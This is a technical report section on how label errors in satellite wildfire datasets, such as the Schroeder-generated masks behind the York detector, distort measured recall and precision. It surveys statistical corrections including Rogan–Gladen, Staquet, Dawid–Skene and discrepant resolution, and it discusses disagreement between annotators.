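Test results depend on labels that may be wrong, whatever unit the tester counts. Label noise means labels that are wrong under the definition of a fire being used, so a "fire" label on a controlled stubble burn is noise only if the classifier is meant to detect only wildfires. Testers therefore need a settled definition before they can count the errors.

### Random, class-dependent and item-dependent noise

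Label noise is random if every item has the same chance of a wrong label, for example because an annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button. It is class-dependent if the chance differs between fires and non-fires but is the same within each class. For example, an annotator may miss three in ten fires, whatever they look like, but never label a non-fire as a fire. Noise is item-dependent if the chance depends on what the item looks like. For example, a threshold rule may label nearly every forest correctly but mistake nearly every shiny factory roof for a fire.

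A short calculation shows why a model can learn well from some noisy labels. Take all the pixels with a certain appearance, and let p be the share that are really on fire. Let a be the share of fires with the label "no fire", and b the share of non-fires with the label "fire". The share of these pixels with the label "fire" is then:

(1 − a − b)p + b

If a and b are both 10%, this comes to 0.8p + 0.1, which is above one half exactly when p is. A network that learns the more common label for each appearance gives the right answer, even though one label in ten is wrong. If a is 60% and b is zero, pixels that are certainly on fire are labeled "fire" only 40% of the time, and the network learns to output "no fire". The developers can correct for this by lowering the threshold for reporting fire from an estimated probability of 50% to 20%, but they need to know roughly how many fires the labels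 omit.

No such correction works for the factory roofs. If 90% of shiny roofs have the label "fire", training on more of them will only raise the probability of fire that the network assigns to shiny roofs.

Errors in the test labels don't average out in this way, because each one can cause a correct answer to be scored as a mistake, or the reverse. A network that learned to detect fires correctly despite noisy training labels would be scored as wrong each time it detected a real fire that the test labels omit.

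Labels from an algorithm mostly have item-dependent noise because the algorithm applies the same rule everywhere. If it is wrong about one roof, it will probably be wrong about the next.

### The masks behind the York detector

Hawkins and colleagues took their training data and their 1,000 labelled test tiles from *A Large-Scale Dataset for Active Fire Detection/Segmentation (Landsat-8)* (2020). Gabriel de Almeida Pereira and colleagues made this data set from more than 31,000 Landsat 8 images of South America taken in 2018. They cut the images into patches of 128 by 128 pixels and ran the Schroeder tests on each patch. They kept over a million patches with at least one fire pixel and added an equal number of randomly chosen patches with none. A false alarm anywhere on the continent could therefore enter the data set as a fire, and a fire that the tests missed could enter as an example of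 no fire.

*Active Fire Detection in Landsat-8 Imagery* describes a different data set that the same team released later. The data set covers most of the world in August 2020 and has masks from three algorithms: the Schroeder tests, a method by Murphy and colleagues, and GOLI, the method by Kumar and Roy. It also has two combined masks. The intersection mask marks a pixel only if all three algorithms do, and the voting mask marks it if at least two do. A smaller part, from September 2020, has masks that an expert drew by hand.

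The two data sets are easy to confuse. *Analyzing Multispectral Satellite Imagery of South American Wildfires Using Deep Learning* (2022) uses patches from the South American data and describes their masks as either manually annotated or generated from the Schroeder conditions. A reader could wrongly assume that a person had checked some of the labels, but the data set's description mentions only the conditions.

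The York team's description matches the older data set, so its labels came from the Schroeder tests alone. They almost certainly lacked the multi-temporal tests, which use earlier images to separate steel mills from vegetation fires. The data set's description doesn't mention these tests, and Fusioka, a member of the Brazilian team, confirms in the dissertation *Detecção de fogo ativo por aprendizado profundo em imagens provenientes do satélite* (2021) that the team left them out of the later data set. Fusioka also notes that comparing images over time takes a lot of computing and suits small data sets, which is a plausible reason for leaving the tests out of the much larger South American one.

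The patches in the South American data also overlap by half, both horizontally and vertically, and the Brazilian team kept every patch with a fire pixel, so most fire pixels appear in four patches. Hawkins and colleagues don't say whether they kept overlapping patches out of the test set. If they divided the patches at random, the same roof could have appeared in both the training and test sets with the same wrong label.

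### How far the algorithms differ

Fusioka compared the three algorithms with the expert's masks, which cover 13 Landsat images, ten of them with fires. The scores are per pixel:

| Source of the mask | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder | 88.1% | 70.2% |
| Murphy | 76.6% | 96.1% |
| GOLI | 82.3% | 68.4% |
| Intersection of all three | 92.6% | 57.6% |
| Voting, at least two of three | 87.7% | 79.1% |
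| Best network, trained on voting masks | 87.2% | 92.4% |

The Murphy algorithm would meet a requirement to find 95% of the expert's fire pixels, but the Schroeder tests would fall short by 25 percentage points. These figures may depend heavily on a few large fires, since one image of California contains 55,386 fire pixels.

Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Schroeder and colleagues often saw moderately bright pixels beside a fire, which they attributed mainly to processing that smears the fire's light into neighbouring pixels. They did not count these pixels as missed fires, but an expert drawing around a bright patch could easily include them.

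Combining the algorithms helps only where they make different mistakes. Fusioka shows a town where all three algorithms reported false fires but their intersection avoided them. In an image of Milan, however, all three made errors, and so did the networks trained on them. The intersection also omitted 42% of the pixels that the expert marked. Researchers still use automatic masks because there are so many images, as *Fighting Fires from Space* (2025) explains when describing its use of this data set.

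Fusioka's networks show how training can remove some label errors and preserve others. GOLI found 68.4% of the expert's fire pixels, while a network trained on GOLI's masks found 94.2% with almost the same precision. In one image, GOLI had correctly flagged many pixels as fire and then discarded them because its water test misclassified them as water. The network evidently learned to recognize fire from the pixels that GOLI had kept.

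The Murphy masks gave no such improvement. They tend to show fires as thicker than they are, and the networks trained on them had a precision of 73% to 76%, slightly lower than that of the algorithm itself. When an error recurs around most fires, the network learns it as part of the pattern.

Fusioka also set the networks to report fire at a probability of 25% instead of the usual 50%, after this improved the F-score by one or two points in early tests. A lower cutoff makes sense when the training masks omit many fires, and it may account for part of the networks' higher recall.

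One of these networks has a similar design to the York detector, uses the same three bands and was also trained on Schroeder masks. Its recall was 88.8% against other Schroeder masks but 80.5% against the expert's, and its IoU fell from 0.81 to 0.74. The two sets of masks covered different images, so the labels may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the York detector would probably have scored lower against hand-drawn masks.

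### A low average and a bad scene

Schroeder and colleagues report a commission error of 0.2% for their algorithm. They ran it on 13 scenes, applied the multi-temporal tests, and counted the remaining fire pixels that lay on factories and other urban structures. Some scenes did far worse than the average:

| Scene | Pixels marked as fire | Removed by multi-temporal tests | Commission error in the rest |
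|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7,154 | 3 | 0.0% |
| Northern India | 4,737 | 73 | 0.1% |
| Australia | 3,533 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Iraq | 1,400 | 1,289 | 0.0% |
| Indonesia | 65 | 3 | 16.1% |
| China | 179 | 153 | 34.6% |
| All 13 scenes | 21,314 | 1,560 | 0.2% |

More than half of the remaining pixels come from the South African and Australian scenes, which contain no errors. If every scene counted equally, the average error rate would be 4.5%. The 34.6% rate for China is imprecise because it comes from 9 errors among 26 pixels, but it is a better guide to the risk of error than 0.2% for anyone planning to use the algorithm over factories.

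Even the Chinese figure is too favourable for labels like York's, because Schroeder and colleagues calculated it after the multi-temporal tests had removed 153 pixels. Without those tests, 162 of the 179 fire pixels, or 91%, would have been wrong labels for vegetation fires. Across all 13 scenes, the error would rise from 0.2% to about 7.5%. Most of that increase comes from gas flares in Iraq, which are real flames, so the increase would be much smaller if the classifier were meant to detect anything burning.

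The counting method also misses some errors, such as false detections on bare desert, because it counts only those on urban structures. Fusioka found that the Schroeder tests produced such false detections in the Sahara.

### The urban failure

The York network produced no false positives in its internal test on 1,000 labelled tiles. Hawkins and colleagues had included samples with large reflective surfaces in their data to look for false detections. But if a hot roof had been wrongly labelled as fire, the test would have counted its detection as correct.

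People from another organisation then collected the verification images. They chose a different part of the world for each land type: New Zealand for temperate rainforest, North Dakota for farmland, Greater Tokyo for urban areas, southern New England for industry and the Canadian Prairies for grassland. They didn't tell the developers which images contained fires.

Every urban image failed, with many false detections. The only other image to fail did so because the mask was out of position. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the network was unsuitable for detecting fires in urban areas and that the safety case should record this as a limit on its use.

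The obvious explanation is a shared error, in which the network and its labels make the same mistake on the same items. This fits the team's warning about urban heat, and the Schroeder tests did mistake buildings for fires in the Chinese scene and in Milan. But the industrial images passed, with at most one exception, and factories have hot roofs too. Perhaps the New England sites had fewer large reflective roofs. The South American training data may also have included few cities like Tokyo, or the network may have needed the near-infrared band, which the Schroeder tests use to distinguish bright surfaces from fires.

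The team could have checked this by running the Schroeder tests on the Tokyo images. If the tests had marked the same buildings, the network had probably learned the mistake from its labels, and correcting the labels would help. If not, the team would have needed more urban examples or another band. Hawkins and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Ruling out urban use is reasonable, but the requirements still list urban land as in scope, so the network fails MLSR4 as written. The satellite will also still photograph towns as it passes over Oregon, so someone has to suppress the alerts from them. That could hide real fires at the edge of a town, where Schroeder and colleagues note that large wildfires threaten lives and property.

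### Correcting the masks by hand

The most direct remedy is to correct the masks by hand. *Land8Fire* (2025) did this for 26 Landsat images from the Brazilian team's later data. One annotator compared the Schroeder masks with infrared images and changed them where they looked wrong. *Land8Fire* also checked some masks against other bands and the other two algorithms, and re-annotated a small batch several weeks later to test consistency.

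The Schroeder tests score very differently depending on who checked them and how:

| Reference | Precision of the Schroeder tests | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues: search for urban false alarms after the multi-temporal tests | 99.8% | Not measured |
| Fusioka: masks drawn by an expert | 88.1% | 70.2% |
| *Land8Fire*: Schroeder masks corrected by an annotator | 99.8% | 83.0% |

The *Land8Fire* figures imply that the annotator added many fire pixels but removed only about one in 400. The original masks may have contained few false alarms, but people who start from an existing mask may also tend to leave doubtful pixels alone. The choice of images also made false alarms less likely, because the team picked 19 of the 26 images for having more than 950 fire pixels and then kept only the areas around groups of fires. A factory roof far from any wildfire would rarely have been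 included, so these corrections would probably do little to solve York's problem in cities.

The best network trained on the corrected masks used the near-infrared band and the two short-wave infrared bands, and had a recall of 97.2% and a precision of 96.7%. On the same masks, its recall was about 14 percentage points higher than that of the Schroeder tests, and its precision was 3 points lower. *Land8Fire* doesn't report a network trained on the uncorrected masks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better labels. Fusioka's results suggest that a network might have improved on the Schroeder tests even without the corrections. Kovaleski and colleagues also used the *Land8Fire* masks, so their very high detection rates depend on the same annotator's decisions.

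About 30% of the patches in the Brazilian team's later data appear to contain only one fire pixel, and the *Land8Fire* team suspects that many of these pixels in the automatic masks are false alarms. The team may be right, since about half of the likely false alarms that Schroeder and colleagues found were single pixels. But a few square metres of flame can also produce a single fire pixel, so deleting all such pixels would remove many of the small fires that an early warning system most needs to learn to detect.

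For their 2026 California data set, Mitra and colleagues had an analyst review 233 of the 432 test images without seeing the existing masks, so that the masks would not influence the review. The analyst could mark areas as uncertain. The masks came from a simple rule that selects pixels that are bright in short-wave infrared and at least four times brighter there than in near infrared, then extends each fire by up to two pixels under looser thresholds.

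The analyst's labels matched the rule's on 89.7% of the images and differed on about 24. The analyst couldn't confirm fire in about 30% of the images that the rule had labeled "fire", so most of the differences were probably images that only the rule had labeled that way. A "fire" label was therefore much less reliable than a "no fire" label. However, the analyst was also working from satellite images, so some of the unconfirmed fires may have been real.

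Mitra and colleagues published the review separately and left the original masks unchanged. Their network reached an IoU of 0.837 against those masks. They describe this score as a measure of how well the network reproduces the rule. The network's input includes both bands that the rule uses, so a high score is not surprising. They don't report its score against the analyst's masks, which would have shown how much the result depends on the labels.

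Labels can also be in the wrong place. Vanunu and colleagues took their labels for Meteosat images from VIIRS, but the two view the ground from different angles, so the same fire can appear at locations several kilometres apart. For each VIIRS detection, they therefore labelled as fire the pixel with the strongest fire signal in a 3 by 3 square of Meteosat pixels. This is sensible, but it makes the label depend on the image that the classifier will see. If a small fire is burning beside hot bare ground, the label may go to the bare ground.

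Vanunu and colleagues also trained one of their three models only on pixels with at least two VIIRS detections, because this gave the best results. Requiring two detections probably reduces the number of wrong labels, but it also removes examples of small fires, which may be part of why that model was slightly worse than the other two at detecting them. The three models reached F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.61, compared with 0.25 and 0.38 for the existing threshold products. They don't give scores for models trained without the adjusted labels, so the adjustment's effect is unknown.

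### What rules ask of labels

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete for the intended purpose. It also requires developers to manage labelling properly. Some errors are therefore allowed, but the Act doesn't specify how many. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems for dispatching firefighters, so it could plausibly cover a wildfire alert service. The requirements for the listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest.

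ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, makes managing data sets a distinct part of safety work. Developers write requirements for a data set, check that it meets them and maintain it over time. Similarly, under AMLAS, developers justify their data requirements, including those for accuracy, and then show that the data meet them. Under both, developers decide how accurate the labels must be.

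The York team's requirement DR8, that every sample containing a fire must have a correct label, is stricter than the wording of Article 10. When Hawkins and colleagues checked a subset of the masks, they found "a small level of error" and accepted it as a common limitation of large data sets. Accepting some error may be reasonable, but it doesn't meet DR8. They don't report how many errors they found or where, so a reader can't tell whether the errors were scattered at random or concentrated in towns.

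Their method of checking was also weak for this purpose, because they compared the masks with visible-light images. Fusioka shows a scene in which only smoke is visible in ordinary light, while the fire stands out clearly in short-wave infrared. In *Land8Fire*, a network given only the visible bands had an F1 score of 33%, compared with 97% for one given the near-infrared and short-wave infrared bands. But visible images would be good for recognising a fire mask on top of a factory, so the same check could have revealed the urban errors if the team had applied it to enough towns.

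## How label errors distort the measured result

Label errors can make the same detector look worse or better than it is, because a tester can only count agreement with the labels. Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades, since doctors rarely know for certain who has a disease. Douglas Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test that finds 98% of cases but appears to find only 67.1% because the reference test makes mistakes. They also show that such mistakes can push the result in either direction. (Douglas Hawkins is a statistician, not the Hawkins of the York safety case.)

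### The formula for measured recall

Suppose that every tile either contains a fire or doesn't, and that the detector's errors are independent of the labels' errors. This means that the detector is as likely to find a fire the labels missed as any other fire. It is also no more likely to raise a false alarm on a tile with a false "fire" label than on any other tile without a fire. Five numbers then determine the measured recall:

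- p, the prevalence, is the share of tiles that contain a fire.
- a, the label recall, is the share of fires with the label "fire".
- b, the label specificity, is the share of tiles without a fire that have the label "no fire".
- s is the detector's true recall.
- c is the detector's true specificity.

The tester takes all the tiles with the label "fire" and calculates the share in which the detector also reports one:

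measured recall = [p·a·s + (1 − p)(1 − b)(1 − c)] / [p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

The denominator is the share of all tiles labelled "fire". It adds p·a, the share that contain a fire and are labelled correctly, to (1 − p)(1 − b), the share that contain no fire but are labelled "fire". The numerator includes only the tiles from these two groups in which the detector reports fire. The detector reports fire in a share s of the tiles that contain one and a share 1 − c of the tiles that don't.

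Take a million tiles with p = 1%, a = 90%, b = 99.9%, s = 99% and c = 99.9%:

| | Tiles with the label "fire" | Those where the detector reports fire |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a fire | 9,000 | 8,910 |
| Contain no fire | 990 | 1 |
| Total | 9,990 | 8,911 |

The measured recall is 8,911/9,990, or 89.2%. The detector finds 99% of fires but fails a requirement to find 95%.

The 1,000 fires that the labels missed have almost no effect on this score, because the tester never looks for them. Nearly all the damage comes from the 990 false labels. Only one no-fire tile in a thousand has a false label, but there are 99 times as many no-fire tiles as fires. The detector correctly ignores 989 of the false labels, and the tester counts each one as a missed fire. With the other numbers unchanged, small differences in label specificity have a large effect:

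| Label specificity | Measured recall of the same detector |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.0% |
| 99.99% | 97.9% |
| 99.9% | 89.2% |
| 99% | 47.2% |

A perfect detector's measured recall equals the precision of the labels. If about 7.5% of the "fire" labels are wrong, as in the Schroeder scenes without the multi-temporal tests, a detector that found every vegetation fire and nothing else would have a measured recall of only about 92.5%.

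Fires missing from the labels lower measured precision. In the example, the detector reports 10,890 fires, and 1,979 of them count as false alarms. Half of those are real fires missing from the labels, so a true commission error of 9.1% is measured as 18.2%.

### A copy of the labels

A detector that reproduced every label exactly would have a measured recall of 100% and pass the test. Its true recall would be only 90%, because it would miss the same 1,000 fires that the labels miss. It would also raise 990 false alarms, which the tester would count as correct. The detector that finds 99% of fires fails the same test.

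The direction of the bias depends on whether the detector and the labels share errors. Independent label errors lower the measured recall of any detector that is better than guessing, while shared errors can raise it above the true value, even if they overlap only partly. In an example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the reference test misses half of all cases but never gives a false positive. A new test that finds 80% of cases has a measured recall of 80% if its errors are independent of the reference test's. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, its measured recall is 96%.

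Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, consider it reasonable to assume independent errors when two tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The York network and the Schroeder tests both use short-wave infrared light from the same image to detect fires, so some shared error seems almost unavoidable. For example, thick smoke could hide a fire from both.

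A high score can be evidence that the network repeats errors in the labels. Suppose that 7.5% of the labelled fires in York's internal test were not vegetation fires, and take the published detection rate of 99.2% at face value. Even if the network found every real fire, it must also have reported fire at at least about 89% of the false ones. Nobody has published the actual share of false labels in that test, and it may have been much lower.

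### Correcting for known error rates

If the tester knows how often the labels are wrong, some algebra can remove the bias. The best-known correction comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If p* is the share of tiles with the label "fire", then:

true prevalence = (p* + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

In the example, 0.999% of tiles are labeled "fire", and the formula gives the true figure of 1%. The formula corrects the number of fires but not the detector's recall.

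Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, show how uncertain a corrected estimate can be. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's error rates reduced the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the estimate of the test's specificity, which was based on only 32 people without HIV.

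A related method by Staquet and colleagues corrects recall. Let N be the number of tiles, L the number with the label "fire", R the number where the detector reports fire, and A the number where both do. The formula can be rearranged as:

corrected recall = [A − (1 − b)R] / [L − (1 − b)N]

If the errors are independent, the numerator equals the number of fires found times a + b − 1, and the denominator equals the total number of fires times the same factor. The factor cancels, leaving the true recall. For the detector in the example, this is (8,911 − 10.9)/(9,990 − 1,000), or 99.0%.

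*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared Staquet's correction method with Brenner's in simulations. Staquet's method was better when errors were independent, but both methods did badly when errors were not independent. On real data from a test for precancerous cells, the uncorrected recall was 65%. Brenner's method changed it to 50% and Staquet's to 89%, so the choice of correction could decide whether doctors used the test.

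Staquet's method can also give impossible values when prevalence is below 10%, as it usually is for fire tiles. Suppose the tester checks 1,000 no-fire tiles and finds one false label. The 95% confidence limits for label specificity are about 99.44% and 99.997%, and across that range the corrected recall varies from 89% to 200%.

For the copy of the labels, the formula gives 111%, which at least warns the tester that something is wrong. Partly shared errors may give no warning. Consider an "overlapping" detector that has some of the same weaknesses as the labels:

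| Tiles | Number | Independent detector reports fire | Overlapping detector reports fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, label "fire" | 9,000 | 8,910 | 8,550 |
| Fire, label "no fire" | 1,000 | 990 | 200 |
| No fire, label "fire" | 990 | 1 | 361 |
| No fire, label "no fire" | 989,010 | 989 | 1,779 |

The tester doesn't know which tiles truly contain fire, so they can't separate the rows that share a label. Both detectors report fire in 8,911 tiles labeled "fire" and 1,979 labeled "no fire", so their test results are identical. Both have a corrected recall of 99.0%, but the overlapping detector finds only 8,750 of the 10,000 fires, or 87.5%.

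### Bounds without independence

A tester who knows the label error rates can calculate the range of possible recalls without knowing how often the labels and the classifier are wrong on the same examples. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) takes this approach, starting with no assumption about how the two sets of errors are related.

In the example, the labels and the detector agree on 8,911 fires. At least 7,921 of these are real, because there are only 990 false fire labels. The detector also reports fire in 1,979 tiles labelled "no fire". Up to 1,000 of these could be real fires, because the labels missed 1,000. The true recall is therefore between 79.2% (7,921/10,000) and 99.1% (9,911/10,000).

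The test can't show whether either detector meets the 95% requirement, even though a million tiles leave almost no sampling error. More tiles with the same kind of labels wouldn't narrow the range. The copy is easier to judge because it must have found exactly the 9,000 fires that the labels include, so its recall is 90% and it fails the requirement.

### Estimating errors from several imperfect sources

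Often nobody knows the label error rates. Hui and Walter found a way to estimate them by applying two imperfect tests to two populations with different prevalences. The six unknowns are the two prevalences and each test's false positive and false negative rates. The two populations provide three independent counts each, just enough to solve for all six. The method assumes that the tests make independent errors and have the same error rates in both populations.

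Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the newer test missed 3.1% of cases and the standard one 3.4%. Among 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the newer test had missed 3.3% and the standard one 3.0%. The agreement is encouraging, but those patients came from the same sanatorium study, and both tests rely on skin reactions, so their errors may not be independent.

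For fires, the two populations might be a forest and an industrial region. The assumption of equal error rates would probably fail, because the Schroeder tests had almost no false alarms in one scene and many in another.

Three independent tests on a single population are enough to estimate the prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three yes-or-no tests have eight possible patterns of results, which provide seven independent counts to estimate these seven unknowns.

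The Dawid–Skene model extends the idea to many annotators and more than two classes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) developed it for errors in patient records. The procedure can start with the majority label for each item as a provisional answer. It then estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of error, uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

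A model that accounts for each annotator's accuracy can be much better than a majority vote. Suppose half the tiles contain fires, two careless annotators are each right 60% of the time, and a careful one is right 95% of the time. If both careless annotators report a fire and the careful one doesn't, the majority label is "fire". But the probability of getting these three labels is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 if there is a fire and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152 if there isn't, so the model puts the probability of fire at about 11%.

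Multiplying the annotators' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the true answer, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies as the model's key assumption. If three annotators who are each right 90% of the time all report a fire, the model gives a 99.9% probability of fire. But if the annotators are three algorithms reacting to the same hot roof, their agreement may provide little more evidence than one report.

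*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to two language models that classified code comments. Two classifiers and one population provide too few counts to determine all the error rates, so the researchers also used 400 human labels for starting values and assumed that the classifiers were usually right. They also assumed that the classifiers' errors were independent, which is doubtful if the two language models learned from similar text.

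Shared errors can also make the most accurate source look inaccurate. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* simulated blood tests whose results were correlated among infected people. An analysis that wrongly assumed independence underestimated the specificity of a separate laboratory culture, and the underestimate grew with the correlation. Similarly, if several satellite algorithms missed the same smoky fires, a latent class model might overestimate the false-alarm rate of a field record that included them.

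The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) notes that different models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different error rates. It recommends reporting results for a range of models and assumptions.

### Why checking only the disagreements fails

The most direct remedy is to relabel some tiles using a better source. Spending the whole budget on tiles where the detector and the label disagree is tempting, because one of them must be wrong. Medical researchers call this approach discrepant resolution.

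In the example, the independent detector disagrees with the labels in 3,058 cases, and correcting the labels in those cases gives a recall of 99.1%, close to the true 99.0%. The overlapping detector has the same number of disagreements, but correcting them leaves 361 false fires that it and the labels both reported and 800 real fires that both missed. Its measured recall is then 95.3%, so it passes. The copy has no disagreements with the labels, so there is nothing to check.

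| | Independent detector | Overlapping detector | Copy of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True recall | 99.0% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Measured against the labels | 89.2% | 89.2% | 100% |
| Corrected, assuming independence | 99.0% | 99.0% | 111% |
| After relabelling the disagreements | 99.1% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Range from known label error rates | 79.2% to 99.1% | 79.2% to 99.1% | 90.0% |

The FDA advises against using results revised in this way. It says that to get unbiased estimates, researchers must also check at least some of the cases where the two tests agree, and must use a reference standard for the checks.

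Douglas Hawkins and colleagues show how to do this with an invented set of 3,000 specimens, in which the new test appears to find 90% of cases. They imagine checking 200 random specimens from each of the four combinations of results and weighting the answers by the size of each group. This gives a recall of 95.6%, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. Correcting only the disagreements would have given 98.6%, an error in the opposite direction. The 800 checks give about the same precision as 1,450 checks on specimens chosen without regard to their results.

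Rare events require a larger sample. In the fire example, the independent detector and the labels agree on "no fire" in about 988,000 tiles. The detector's recall would fall below 95% if more than about 430 of those tiles, or one in 2,300, contained fires. To rule that out with 95% confidence, a tester would have to check about 6,900 of them at random and find no fires. Sampling smoky or industrial areas more heavily could reduce that number, provided the tester weights the results correctly.

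Fire crews can't supply this sample by visiting alerts. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that researchers overestimate recall and underestimate specificity when they check positive results more often than negative ones and leave out the unchecked cases.

### Label errors in general test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used trained models to flag labels that looked wrong, then asked five online workers to judge each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of quick drawings.

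For ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of 50,000 images, or about 6%. Experts then reviewed 1,000 images that the model had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them. Adding these brought the estimate for the whole set to about 20%. However, more than half of the problems in the unflagged images were that two labels were correct, and only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a clear alternative label.

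Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the images with clear label errors. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce more of the labeling errors, even on images they hadn't seen in training.

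Part of the reversal may arise because Northcutt and colleagues used ResNet-50 to flag errors and suggest the corrected labels, which could favour related models such as ResNet-18. Even so, the result shows a risk in choosing a model by its test score. The York team chose its network using internal test data labelled by the same source as the training data, so it may have favoured a candidate that was better at reproducing those labels.

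### When the person checking is wrong

Relabelling also depends on the accuracy of whoever does it. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this at a factory that tests refrigerator compressors by their vibrations. Four automatic detectors screened 46,023 units, and a trained reviewer checked 1,161 of them.

The factory's rule gave a unit a higher risk rating when several detectors responded strongly. But the reviewer found problems in 25.2% of the high-risk units, 13.8% of the medium-risk ones and 26.1% of the low-risk ones. One reason was that two of the detectors reacted to the same bursts of noise and corrupted recordings. When those two agreed, the reviewer confirmed only 21% of their alarms, compared with 40% of the alarms from a different detector on its own.

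Feng and colleagues then gave the reviewer 50 difficult recordings without saying which were faulty. Half came from units with a deliberately created fault. The reviewer couldn't decide on ten of the recordings. Among the rest, the reviewer recognised 19 of the 21 faulty units but only 8 of the 19 normal ones.

After a Rogan–Gladen correction for the reviewer's errors, the share of faulty units rose with the risk rating, as the factory had expected. Among units without an alarm, the estimated share that were faulty fell from 13.3% to between 4% and 10%. The team used the corrected figures to write a new rule for ranking alarms.

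The reviewer's specificity of 42% can't apply to the whole production line, because a reviewer who wrongly rejected 58% of normal units would have found problems in far more than 13.3% of the units without an alarm. Some groups were harder to judge than others, so Feng and colleagues corrected each group separately. This is sensible, but the results then depend on an estimate of each group's difficulty as well as on a blind test with only 40 decided cases.

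### Spending the position tolerance twice

Label errors distort distances as well as counts. Hawkins and colleagues checked the mask against the label, so the allowances in DR9 and MLSR1 can add up to nearly 12 pixels, or 360 metres. The system limit is 200 metres.

Under the York data requirements, this error always favours the network. DR6 requires the label to include the whole fire, so the distance measured from the label to any point outside it is never greater than the true distance from the fire. If the label extends the full 180 metres allowed beyond the fire, only 20 metres of the 200-metre limit remain, which is less than one pixel. To guarantee that limit, the tester would have to fail any mask that extended even one pixel beyond the label.

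Shared position errors are harder to catch. If an image is misplaced by 300 metres on the map, a label and a mask drawn on it are both off by the same distance. They could match perfectly even though the alert would send a crew to the wrong place.

To find such errors, the tester needs positions from another source. FIRMS, whose location precision Hawkins and colleagues give as 375 metres or 1 kilometre, would have been too coarse even if its satellites had passed at the same time. Aircraft images with 20-metre pixels, like those from the Williams Flats fire, could work if the aircraft's positions were accurate and it passed at nearly the same time as the satellite. The tester could then measure the distance from the mask to the fire without adding the label's error to the network's.

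## Borderline cases and disagreement between annotators

The methods for correcting label errors assume that every tile either contains a fire or doesn't, but some tiles are unclear under the definition of "active fire". A field that burned an hour ago may be mostly ash with a few glowing embers, and the definition doesn't specify how much of the ground has to be burning. Two careful annotators could label that field differently without either being wrong.

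### Three reasons for two labels

Suppose two analysts look at the same faint patch in a satellite image, and only one labels it as fire. One may have made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button. The image may lack the information they need, for example because thin smoke covers the patch, in which case they would agree if they could see the ground. Or they may both think the patch is ash with a few embers, but disagree about whether that counts as a fire.

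These problems need different remedies:

| Reason for the disagreement | More annotators | Better images | A sharper definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Usually outvote it | May make it less likely | Helps only if unclear instructions caused it |
| Missing information | Can't supply it | Can remove it | Doesn't help |
| Unsettled definition | Only measure the split | Don't help | Removes it |

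If five annotators each mislabel 10% of images, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong on only 0.9%. But suppose 60% of all qualified analysts would call a patch of embers a fire. A panel of five would then label it "fire" 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. The larger panel's label is more repeatable because it more reliably reflects which use of the word "fire" is more common among analysts, but it adds no information about what was on the ground.

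Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, give an example of missing information. Annotators had to decide whether a shopper was describing a laptop or a jacket, and one of the sentences was "I am going to buy a new cheap one". Extra annotators can't settle which product the shopper meant, but the shopper could have done so with one word. Papenmeier and colleagues also cite research in which the level of disagreement about an item usually stayed the same even with many annotations.

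It is often hard to tell why annotators disagree, because they usually record only their answers. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes annotation uncertainty, which better annotators or tools can reduce, from inherent uncertainty, which they generally can't. Inherent uncertainty includes both missing information and unsettled class definitions. It helps to separate these two causes when writing a safety requirement, because a team can settle a definition in a meeting but may need a different camera to supply missing information.

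Stutz and colleagues discussed some especially uncertain skin cases with two dermatologists, who blamed most of the disagreement on missing information or inconclusive images and only a little on annotators' mistakes. The exercise was small and informal, but it suggests that treating all disagreement as label noise would be wrong in dermatology.

### The simulated pass over Oregon

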